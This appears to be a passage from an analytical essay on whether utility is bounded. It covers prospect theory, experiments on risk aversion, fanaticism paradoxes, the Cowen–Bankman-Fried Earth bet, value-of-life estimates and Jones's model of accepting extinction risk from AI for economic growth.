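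The price is finite only if the exponent of the value function is smaller than that of the weighting function. Blavatskyy lists estimates from eight studies, and six fail this condition. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's study is one of the two that meet it, with exponents of 0.37 for the value function and 0.56 for the weighting function. With those numbers the game is worth about $19, still far more than the few dollars people offer.

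*Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) shows that cumulative prospect theory can assign infinite value to a gamble even when its average payoff is finite. Consider a gamble that always pays at least $1 and, for any x of at least 1, has a probability of x^(−1.2) of paying more than x dollars. It pays $6 on average, but its value under Tversky and Kahneman's parameters is infinite. Expected utility theory avoids this problem for any concave utility function, bounded or not.

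Rieger and Wang discuss four repairs:

- Economists could apply the theory only to gambles with limited prizes, or with very large prizes that are extremely unlikely. This covers many applications, but it restricts which gambles the theory can compare.
- They could require the value function to have the smaller exponent, although most of the estimates contradict this.
- They could use a weighting function that isn't infinitely steep at zero. Rieger and Wang propose a cubic polynomial which, in its simplest version, never gives a tiny chance more than three times its probability.
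- They could put a bound on the value function.

The new weighting function keeps a gamble's value finite whenever its average payoff is finite, but Menger's larger prizes would make the value infinite again. A bounded value function keeps the value of every gamble finite, but it implies that people will refuse some gambles however large the prize. Cox and Sadiraj prove that, when prizes have no limit, a broad class of theories implies either infinite values or implausible refusals. The class includes expected utility, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory.

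None of this is good evidence that people's values are bounded. Tversky and Kahneman recommended their weighting formula as an approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The formula gives an infinite price only when applied to chances far below one in a million, where nobody had measured it.

### Spending commitments

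Rent, mortgages and car payments are hard to change quickly, so a small loss falls entirely on the rest of the budget. In 2007 Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl used this to explain why people can be cautious over moderate stakes without being absurdly cautious over large ones. Their model keeps expected utility theory and needs no loss aversion.

Suppose a household spends $2,000 a month on rent and $2,000 on everything else, with log utility over each. If a $100 loss must come out of this month's other spending, the household will accept a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain is at least about $105. If it could also adjust its rent, it would need about $103. It would refuse a gain of $110 only if its other spending were below $1,100 a month, and any savings would make it more willing to bet. Commitments such as rent are therefore a weak explanation for why comfortably off people refuse $100 bets.

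At higher stakes the household can move. Suppose an even bet would either cost it $2,000 a month for life or raise its income permanently. If it had to keep its present home, losing would leave nothing for food, so no gain would be large enough for it to accept. If it can move somewhere with half the rent, losing leaves it with $1,000 for rent and $1,000 for everything else. It will then accept the bet for a gain of about $4,000 a month, plus something to cover the cost of moving. Commitments make moderate losses worse, but when a household can change them, its underlying utility still determines its attitude to extreme stakes.

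Chetty and Szeidl also found that commitments can make large prizes more attractive. A household can spend a small win on the few things it can easily change, but a large win can also pay for a better home. Someone might therefore insure a car and also buy lottery tickets, which is the opposite of what a ceiling on utility would predict.

### Whether people count their wealth

People's choices between bets can show that their utility of wealth has a ceiling only if they take their wealth into account when choosing. Andersen, Cox and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*, using official Danish records of participants' property, pensions, shares, bank balances, cars and debts. In early 2015, 442 adults in Greater Copenhagen each made 60 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to 6,750 kroner, about $1,000. Each participant had a 10% chance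 of playing one of those choices for real.

The researchers estimated how much of each person's wealth had to be added to the prizes to explain the choices. Average net wealth was about 3.1 million kroner, but participants behaved as if only 19 kroner of it counted, which is less than $3 and not statistically different from zero. In individual estimates, 77% acted as if less than 10 kroner counted, and nobody acted as if all of their wealth did.

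The 19-kroner estimate compares people with different amounts of wealth and assumes they have the same attitude to risk. If wealthier Danes were more risk-averse by temperament, people could appear to ignore wealth they were in fact considering. The prizes were also at most about 0.2% of average wealth. People can sensibly ignore their wealth when the stakes are that small, but they could hardly do so if they stood to lose their house.

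The estimated utility curve has a γ of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.71), so it has no ceiling, though the formula would have allowed one if γ had been above 1. This is mild evidence against a low ceiling on utility for prizes of this size, but it has little bearing on the utility of large fortunes.

Another test varies how much money the same person has in the laboratory. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 choices between a sure sum and a slightly favourable gamble that paid either more or less than that sum. The estimated chance of choosing the sure sum fell from 68% when it was $15 to 33% when it was $135. Rabin's theorem on small and large gambles assumes that a person refuses small bets at every level of wealth, and they conclude that these students don't.

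The result is also hard to explain if students considered everything they owned. One gamble could lose them $8 or gain them $10. An agent with log utility accepts it whenever it has more than $40. If the agent counts only the laboratory money, it refuses at $15 and accepts at $135, as the students generally did. If it also counts $30 in a bank account, it accepts both times. When Andersen and colleagues ran a similar test on 220 of their Danish participants, the participants remained cautious as the sure sum rose. Caution over small bets evidently differs between groups, but neither result fits an agent with ordinary risk aversion over total wealth.

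In the Rotterdam experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, more students refused a gamble when it was presented as including a loss, even though the final payoffs were the same. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also measured loss aversion and found that losses counted about twice as much as gains, which is easily enough to explain why someone would refuse to risk €10 to win €11.

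The question's format may also have mattered. Students faced the basic bet as a yes-or-no choice because earlier research suggested that this format produces the most loss aversion. Fewer students refused essentially the same bet when it was one of two listed options. Loss aversion is still the best explanation for refusals of the basic bet, but an experiment on large stakes would need to vary the format too.

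### An experiment to separate a ceiling from its rivals

A better experiment would keep the probabilities and the loss fixed and raise the prize until the participant accepted the bet. The researchers would need to know the participant's wealth. The loss should be large enough to matter but leave the participant with enough to live on. The participant would also have to believe that the prize was real.

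Suppose someone whose total wealth is $10,000 is offered a coin toss that would either lose them half of it or win them a prize. An agent with log utility accepts if the prize is at least $10,000. The minimum is about $13,700 under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, and $70,000 for an agent with log utility and Buchak's p² weights. An agent with γ = 2, whose utility has a ceiling, refuses at any prize. If the prize were $1 million, only this last agent would refuse.

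The researchers should also offer the same final outcomes, with none presented as a loss, to otherwise similar people who have only $5,000. These people would choose between gaining $5,000 for sure and an even chance of gaining nothing or $1,005,000. In both versions, the safe option leaves a person with $10,000 and the gamble leaves them with $5,000 or $1,010,000, so a ceiling on the utility of total wealth would produce the same choice. If many people refuse the gamble in the first version but accept it in the second, loss aversion is the likely reason.

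Acceptance would be more informative than refusal. If someone risks half their wealth for a chance at $1 million, any ceiling on their utility must be high enough to allow that bet. Refusal might reflect a ceiling, or it might reflect loss aversion so strong that the person would need a $10 million prize to accept.

Several studies have some of these features, but none of those in the table has them all:

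| Study | Raised the prize against a fixed loss | Largest sums | Information about wealth | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | yes | a few hundred dollars | none | flat fee |
| Monti and colleagues | yes | median answer of $3,500 | none | no |
| Andersen and colleagues | no | about $1,000 | official records | 10% chance |
| Harrison and colleagues | no | $230 | varied in the laboratory | one of 100 choices |
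| Cox and colleagues, Germany | no | about €110,000 | varied in the laboratory | small chance |
| Post and colleagues | no | €5 million | none | yes |

Researchers could limit the cost of the prize by playing only one choice in a thousand for real. Each person who accepted the $1 million bet would then cost them about $500 on average. Collecting the losses would be harder. Few universities would let researchers take $5,000 from a volunteer who owned $10,000, and if the researchers supplied the $5,000, participants might not regard losing it as a loss.

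## What bounded and unbounded utility each commit an agent to

Even a perfectly run experiment would leave open whether the people who refused a gamble on a huge prize were right to refuse it, and a mistaken choice is poor evidence of what someone values. People who misjudge the odds, or can't picture the difference between a million dollars and a billion, might choose differently if they thought about it longer. One way to judge a refusal is to work out which other choices it commits a person to, and ask whether they would accept those too. Economists and philosophers have done this for bounded and unbounded utility, and found that both require choices few people would want to make.

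### Long shots and refusals over money

Cox and Sadiraj point out that an agent faces a dilemma when prizes have no limit. If its utility is unbounded, it accepts absurd long shots such as Menger's games, and if its utility is bounded, it refuses gambles with enormous prizes to avoid modest losses.

Unbounded utility leads agents to take long shots. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its winnings, and a game pays 4^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n, with at most 1,000 tosses. Each possible toss adds 1 to the game's expected utility, for a total of 1,000, so the agent values the game at about $1 million. Yet 511 times out of 512, the game pays $262,144 or less. As the maximum number of tosses rises, the amount the agent will pay to play grows without limit.

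On the other side of the dilemma, suppose an agent has the bounded utility function w/(w + 1), where w is its wealth in millions of dollars. If it has $10 million, it refuses to risk $5.5 million on a coin toss, even if the prize is everything on Earth.

When the stakes are money, a utility function with a high enough ceiling, or an unbounded one that rises slowly, avoids the worst of both problems. An agent with log utility will risk 99% of its wealth on a one-in-a-billion chance only if winning multiplies its wealth by about 10 to the power of two billion, which nobody can offer. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the prizes are years of life or numbers of people saved, because many people think that the millionth life saved matters as much as the first.

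### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Utility can be unbounded if an agent only has to rank gambles with finitely many outcomes. Arrow's conclusion that utility must be bounded above and below applies when expected utility theory has to cover every gamble, including those with infinitely many outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. If A is one of Menger's games, no chance of A is small enough, so the axiom fails.

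Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar result without assuming expected utility theory. They call a theory of value reckless if any sure outcome, however good, is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize. Within expected utility theory, this holds exactly when utility is unbounded above.

According to a reckless theory, for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. There is also an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure, and so on. Consider a single gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. This gamble is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, so it is better than x₁ for sure. It is also at least as good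 as the 1/8 chance of x₃ alone, so it is better than x₂ for sure. By the same reasoning, it is better than each of its possible outcomes.

This leads to odd behaviour. Suppose you hold a ticket for such a gamble and can swap it for a ticket for an identical but independent one. You have no reason to pay for the swap beforehand, but once you learn what your ticket has won, you would pay to swap, whatever the result.

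An agent could keep unbounded utility by declining to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but it may then face such gambles without a way to choose. For example, someone who wants to do the most good for future people may be unable to name a maximum number of people who could ever live.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas's main argument uses only gambles with a single finite prize. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for one with a 99.9% × 99.9% chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by a thousandth.

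| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, at some point no number of extra years makes up for a slightly lower chance of success. The third response is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Every trade can then be an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first. An agent without transitive preferences might pay a small fee for every trade,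 and then pay again to get its first ticket back.

If a theory is not timid, for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower chance of working. A finite number of such steps can bring the chance as close to zero as we like, and by transitivity the final ticket is better than the first.

Within expected utility theory, the utility curve determines when an agent stops accepting trades. Suppose that t extra years have a utility of t/(t + 1,000), so that a thousand years gives the agent half its maximum utility. This agent accepts six trades, which leaves it with a 99.4% chance of living another million years. It then refuses any further 0.1% risk, even for a billion times as many years. Beckstead and Thomas think a refusal like this is unreasonably timid, but many people would consider a million years a good place to stop.

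An agent with linear utility accepts all 50,000 trades. An agent with logarithmic utility, set to zero at no extra years, accepts about 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of 10^1,000 years, and another tenfold increase is no longer worth the added risk to it. It is still reckless, because the devil can get it to resume trading by offering to square the number of years each time.

*Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you at once but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a trillion happy years. On average, it gives about 1,000 years, so an agent with linear utility and a normal life expectancy would drink it. The agent whose utility from t happy years is t/(t + 1,000) would drink it only if it had less than about half a minute to live.

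### The cost of stopping

Beckstead and Thomas give several arguments that stopping is worse than it looks. One begins with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change to this gamble makes it save 10,000 lives in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%, which seems clearly better. Each later change multiplies the large number by ten and takes one life off the small number. After 1,000 changes, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the final gamble is no better than the first must reject at least one of the changes, although each risks only one life, with a probability of 0.1%, for a much larger gain.

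Another argument compares two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who is close enough to the upper bound of their utility at 10^10 years will choose the first bet to avoid the extra second. How close they must be depends on the utility curve. The agent with a utility of t/(t + 1,000) would still choose the second bet, if a second of misery is as bad for it as a second of happiness is good. But if the smaller prize were 10^14 years, it would choose the first.

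An agent with bounded utility can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but see a tiny chance that earlier generations faked the records to hide a terrible history. If the records are accurate, utility is already near its upper bound, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing to it. If the records were faked, even a benefit to a few people adds much more. The agent may therefore prefer an act that helps a few people only if the records were faked to one that helps everyone only if they are accurate.

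Other theories of risk don't avoid these choices. Weighting probabilities, as Buchak does, still allows recklessness, and ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold makes the threshold absurdly important. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept long shots at enormous payoffs. In Wilkinson's example, you can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is the better choice, and would still be better if the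 number of possible lives were finite but large enough.

Most people find this hard to believe, but Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust that reaction. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their judgments about a one-in-a-billion chance are weak evidence.

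This is a good reason to discount refusals of tiny chances, but a much weaker reason to discount refusals at even odds, since most people understand a coin toss. If people who refuse at even odds are making a mistake, they are more likely misjudging the prize than the odds. Beckstead and Thomas note that people's intuitions are very unreliable when the options involve large numbers of people.

Wilkinson also argues that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Bounded utility breaks this rule. The agent with a utility of t/(t + 1,000) for t years prefers an even chance of 21 years or nothing to ten years for sure. If we multiply the years by 1,000, it prefers 10,000 years for sure to an even chance of 21,000 years or nothing. Wilkinson accepts such reversals for dollars or apples, because the hundredth apple may be worth less than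 the first. But Wilkinson calls it incoherent to say that extra units of moral value itself are worth less and less.

The argument is weaker against someone who agrees that every life counts equally but dislikes risk. As Alaoui and Penta's work on money illustrates, the utility that governs choices between gambles can flatten even if the underlying value doesn't. Such a person can value the second 10,000 years as much as the first and still decline to bet the first on a coin toss. They would need to explain why they dislike risk so much more at large scales, but their position is coherent.

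### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

A more serious objection is that a bound makes choices depend on events that the chooser can't affect. Let one unit be the value of everything on Earth, and let utility be V/(V + 1), where V is the total value in the universe. If Earth is all there is, the agent won't risk it on a fair coin toss for any prize. If distant galaxies contain another 100 units, the same agent will risk Earth on that toss for a gain of 1.02 units. Earth is then a small part of the total, and utility is almost linear over a change that small.

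The distant past matters in the same way. On this view, someone deciding how much risk to take with a vaccine programme might first need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Wilkinson considers absurd.

One reply is that people already accept something similar about money, since a bet that is reckless for a poor person may be sensible for a rich one. But a rich person can use their remaining money to soften a loss, whereas happy lives in another galaxy don't help people on Earth.

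Wilkinson extends the objection to people who refuse long shots but say the distant past makes no difference. Suppose someone prefers a modest sure benefit to a tiny chance of a vast one. Then add to both options the value of life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. If the uncertainty about that value is wide enough, the long shot becomes at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost every theory of choice then ranks the long shot higher. Yet this person knows they would prefer the sure benefit whatever the archaeologists found. An agent with bounded expected utility avoids this contradiction because some discoveries would change its choice, but that dependence leaves it open to the objection about Egypt.

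Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that unbounded views can't fully ignore distant events either. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters, and consider three gambles:

- W creates 2 lives with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on.
- X has the same probabilities but always creates one life fewer: 1, 3, 7 and so on.
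- Y has the same probabilities and outcomes as X.

W is better than X and better than Y. If distant events don't matter, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But we can link the gambles with an extra coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, X and Y swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, and together they always create twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than a pair of gambles that always creates the same number of lives as they do, which is impossible.

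The proof relies on gambles with infinitely many outcomes. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, an agent that maximizes the expected number of happy lives can ignore distant galaxies, and this is still an advantage of the unbounded view. But Russell sees no reason why distant events should be irrelevant only in the finite case. Russell also proves that the principles behind the Indus Valley argument contradict one another, and that two of them together rule out the conclusion Wilkinson argues for.

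An agent can also have bounded utility without its choices depending on distant events. In a model that Russell describes, the agent assigns one bounded utility to nearby value and another to faraway value, then adds them. Whatever happens in other galaxies contributes a separate amount, which doesn't affect choices about Earth. But no amount of good far away can then make up for a large enough loss nearby, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that lives matter equally wherever they are.

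The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a middle position called permissivism. According to a forum summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. If this is right, neither refusing nor accepting an extreme gamble need be a mistake. Refusals would then be evidence of what particular people value, but not of what everyone ought to value. That is a reasonable conclusion, because each side has found serious problems in the other's view.

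### Double or nothing with the world

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen discussed these ideas with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried described himself as a fairly pure utilitarian and felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing.

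Bankman-Fried's first response was that the second Earth would have to be in a separate universe, because otherwise humanity might have settled it eventually anyway. Cowen asked whether repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Not necessarily, Bankman-Fried replied, since it might lead to an enormously valuable existence instead. He never gave a plain yes, but he didn't reject the bet either. (He later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX customers, as Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, reports. The fraud doesn't tell us whether risk neutrality is correct.)

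Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^29 | about 10^30 | 7.24 |

After ten rounds the expected value is up 22%, while the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%. An agent with linear utility considers this a good deal and would expect an eleventh round to improve it. With no limit on the number of rounds, the agent never has a reason to stop, so it is certain to lose everything eventually. Bankman-Fried's hopeful answer is therefore possible for any fixed number of rounds, but not if play never ends.

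An agent with log utility over the value of the world refuses the first round, because losing everything is infinitely bad. It would play only if at least about 49% of the world survived a loss. Using ln(1 + N) instead, where N is the number of people alive, makes extinction finitely bad. With eight billion people, this agent still refuses to gamble for a second Earth, but it would accept the same odds for a prize of about three billion Earths.

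Whether an agent with bounded utility takes the bet depends on how close the present world is to the upper bound. If the present world has two thirds of the maximum utility, the agent refuses at any prize, because a 51% chance of even the best possible world is worth less than what we have. But if it would take 1,000 Earths to reach half the maximum, with the same kind of curve as before, the agent is willing to play five rounds, which together have a 96.5% chance of destroying the world.

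An agent's beliefs about distant galaxies can also change whether it plays. With a utility of V/(V + 1), an agent that thinks Earth holds all the value in the universe refuses to play for a second Earth. It would play if it believed that other galaxies held more than 48 Earths' worth of value.

Most people would probably reject Cowen's bet. If they take its terms at face value, their refusal is evidence that they are not risk-neutral about the number of Earths. It isn't evidence that their utility is bounded, because the prize is only a doubling, and the agent with the unbounded utility ln(1 + N) refuses the bet too. People may also refuse because they doubt that a copy of Earth would double the value of the world, or because they think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Someone could refuse for either reason without placing any limit on how good the world could be.

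A better question would offer a larger prize and put no existing people at risk. Suppose a machine is about to create one flourishing planet in a distant galaxy, and you can switch it to a setting that has a 51% chance of creating a million such planets and a 49% chance of creating none. Someone who refuses to bet the Earth but would switch the machine probably objects to endangering people who are alive now. Someone who wouldn't switch it, however many planets the gamble might create, is much more likely to have bounded utility.

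## Gambles that stake survival against wealth

People often accept small risks to their own lives for money, for example by taking dangerous jobs. These are real choices, unlike a double-or-nothing bet on the world, and they bear on bounded utility because they show how good people think their lives already are compared with death. If death counts as zero utility, someone who would refuse a 10% risk of immediate death for any amount of money must already have at least 90% of the utility that money could ever give them. Someone who would accept a 90% risk for a large enough fortune must have at most 10% of that utility.

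### The risk that no payment offsets

Jones-Lee (1974), in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, modelled these choices with two utility functions, one for wealth if the person lives and one for wealth if the person dies. The second need not be zero, because people care about what they leave to their families. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, writes the expected utility of someone with wealth W and a probability P of surviving as

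P · A(W) + (1 − P) · D(W),

where A is the utility of wealth when alive and D its utility when dead.

If A has a ceiling A*, a person with no heirs (so that D is zero) who faces no other danger will accept a risk of immediate death of at most 1 − A(W)/A*. This is Jones-Lee's result that, when the utility of wealth is bounded, some risks of death short of certainty are too high for any payment to offset.

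For example, suppose A is w/(w + 1), with wealth in millions of dollars, and the person has $3 million. A is then three quarters of its maximum, so no sum would persuade them to accept a 25% or greater risk of death. They would want $2 million to accept a 10% risk, $12 million for 20% and $72 million for 24%.

Refusing to accept certain death for any sum of money is not evidence that a person's utility is bounded. Broome points out in *Trying to value a life* that if people can't leave money to anyone, no finite sum compensates them for immediate death, so a project that will kill someone has an infinite cost. This is because the dead can't spend money, so a person with unbounded utility would refuse too. Linnerooth credits the economist Theodore Bergstrom with noticing that the same model explains why people who would not sell their lives at any price still take small risks for ordinary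 pay.

Whether someone would risk death for money can depend on whether their heirs would receive it. A parent might accept even certain death for a large enough payment to their children. Human extinction would leave no heirs, so people may accept a higher risk of their own death for money than of extinction.

### How much utility people already have

CRRA utility with γ of 1 or more can describe these choices only if death has a finite utility. *The Value of Life* (2020), a blog post that uses log utility, defines E as the income at which living and not living are equally attractive. It then subtracts ln E from the utility function, which sets the utility of death at zero.

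Linnerooth gives another reason to treat death and poverty separately. Suppose death has the same utility as consuming nothing, and utility is linear in lifetime consumption. An even chance of one or three units of lifetime consumption is then as good as an even chance of four units or immediate death, since both average two. Linnerooth doubts that the average person would be indifferent. If being alive has some value of its own, the first lottery is better.

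Jones works out that value from the price people put on small risks. If 10,000 people each want $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million between them for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Jones takes $10 million as typical for an American aged 40 with 40 years left to live, which is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. In symbols, the ratio is

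v = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

The ratio is the utility of a year of life divided by the utility a year's consumption would provide if every dollar added only as much as the last one.

If consumption is measured in units of its present level, c and u′(c) both equal 1 today under CRRA, so present utility is 6. The upper bound on utility is 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. The average American therefore already has 86% of the maximum at γ = 2 and 92% at γ = 3. The table shows the highest risk of immediate death that this person would accept for a permanent rise in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay constant.

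| γ | Double consumption | Ten times | A thousand times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 42% | 91% | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 54% | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the risk of death is 16.7%. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, someone with log utility who consumes $40,000 a year would play one round to raise that to about $133,000 for life. Anyone with γ above 1.83 would refuse at any price. Most people would probably refuse the $133,000, which counts against log utility if the assumed value of a year of life is right. But they might also refuse for their families' sake or because they find the game repellent.

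The value of life alone can't show that utility has an upper bound. It measures how much utility people have, but γ determines how much more they could get, and published estimates of γ fall on both sides of 1. Bombardini and Trebbi's middle estimate of 1.19 would put the limit at 47%.

The figure of six years is also uncertain. In a national survey that Jones-Lee later helped run for Britain's transport department, one way of asking about risk gave a value of life more than 25 times as high as another. At γ = 2, the highest risk of death worth accepting for unlimited consumption is 14% if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, 25% if it is worth three, and 8% if it is worth twelve.

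These curves also imply an income at which life is no better than death. That income is about $100 a year under log utility, about $5,700 at γ = 2, and about $11,100 at γ = 3. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year and clearly prefer it to dying, so a γ of 2 or 3 can't be right all the way down to poverty. The limits in the table could still be correct, because they depend only on the curve above present consumption. But if a constant γ fails this badly between the incomes of a poor farmer and an American, it is hard to trust it for incomes that rise without limit above the American's.

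### Faster growth at the risk of extinction

Jones applies the same reasoning to a society deciding whether to use advanced AI. In the simpler of two models, each year of using it raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A planner who weighs everyone's utility equally chooses when to stop using the AI, after which consumption stays constant.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption. The loss is 1% of v and the gain is 10% of consumption, so the planner starts using AI when v is 6 and continues until v reaches 10. Growth makes life more valuable, at a rate that depends on γ. Under log utility (γ = 1), v is 6 + ln c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, and a rise of 57% is enough.

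| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

The 1-in-3 risk is the best-known number in the paper, but it depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Under log utility, an annual risk of just under 1.7% is enough to reduce the accepted risk from a third to zero. Jones says that the risk figures are made up. Even at 1%, the gamble raises expected utility by only about 12%, because a two-thirds chance of a utility of 10 is not much better than a certain utility of 6.

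In Jones's other model, AI poses a one-time risk of killing everyone instead of an annual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, if people survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths raise the rate to 2%.

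At γ = 2 the calculation is short. Infinite consumption gives a utility of 7 a year for ever, which is worth 7/0.02 = 350 when discounted at 2%. Without AI, utility starts 1 below the ceiling, and growth shrinks the gap by 2% a year. The discounted value of the gap is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so the future without AI is worth 325. The planner accepts the gamble if the risk is below

1 − 325/350 ≈ 7.1%.

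If consumption stayed constant without AI, the gap would be worth 50 and the limit would be 14%, as in the earlier table. Ordinary growth halves the limit because it would bring people closer to the ceiling even without AI.

If the payoff is 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the limit at γ = 2 is 4.9%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview-based article from Stanford's SIEPR, Jones says 10% annual growth would be just as good as a singularity, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. That is nearly true when utility has a low ceiling. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

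The largest risk people would accept also depends on how rich they are. At γ = 2, in the one-off gamble for unlimited consumption, someone with half of average American consumption would accept a 29% risk, while someone with four times the average would accept only 3.6%. For this reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble on AI. A model with a single planner would therefore leave out much of the disagreement between rich and poor.

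### Longer life as the prize

These limits are low only if higher consumption is AI's sole benefit. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
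|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Higher consumption raises the utility of each year towards a ceiling, but longer life adds more years, and this model doesn't limit their number. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as in the same units. Halving the death rate reduces the planner's total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That alone justifies an extinction risk of 25%, however low the ceiling on utility from consumption is. If AI halved mortality but didn't raise growth, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 26%.

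A person can refuse to risk their life for any sum of money and still risk it for a longer life. Their utility of wealth is bounded, but their refusals do not show that their overall utility is bounded.

Caring more about the future has opposite effects on the two prizes. Jones lowers the planner's discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. The rate can be negative because population growth offsets part of the discounting. Including deaths brings the total discount rate to 0.55%. The limit on extinction risk for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. It approaches zero as the total discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an immense future in which ordinary growth would have made people rich anyway.

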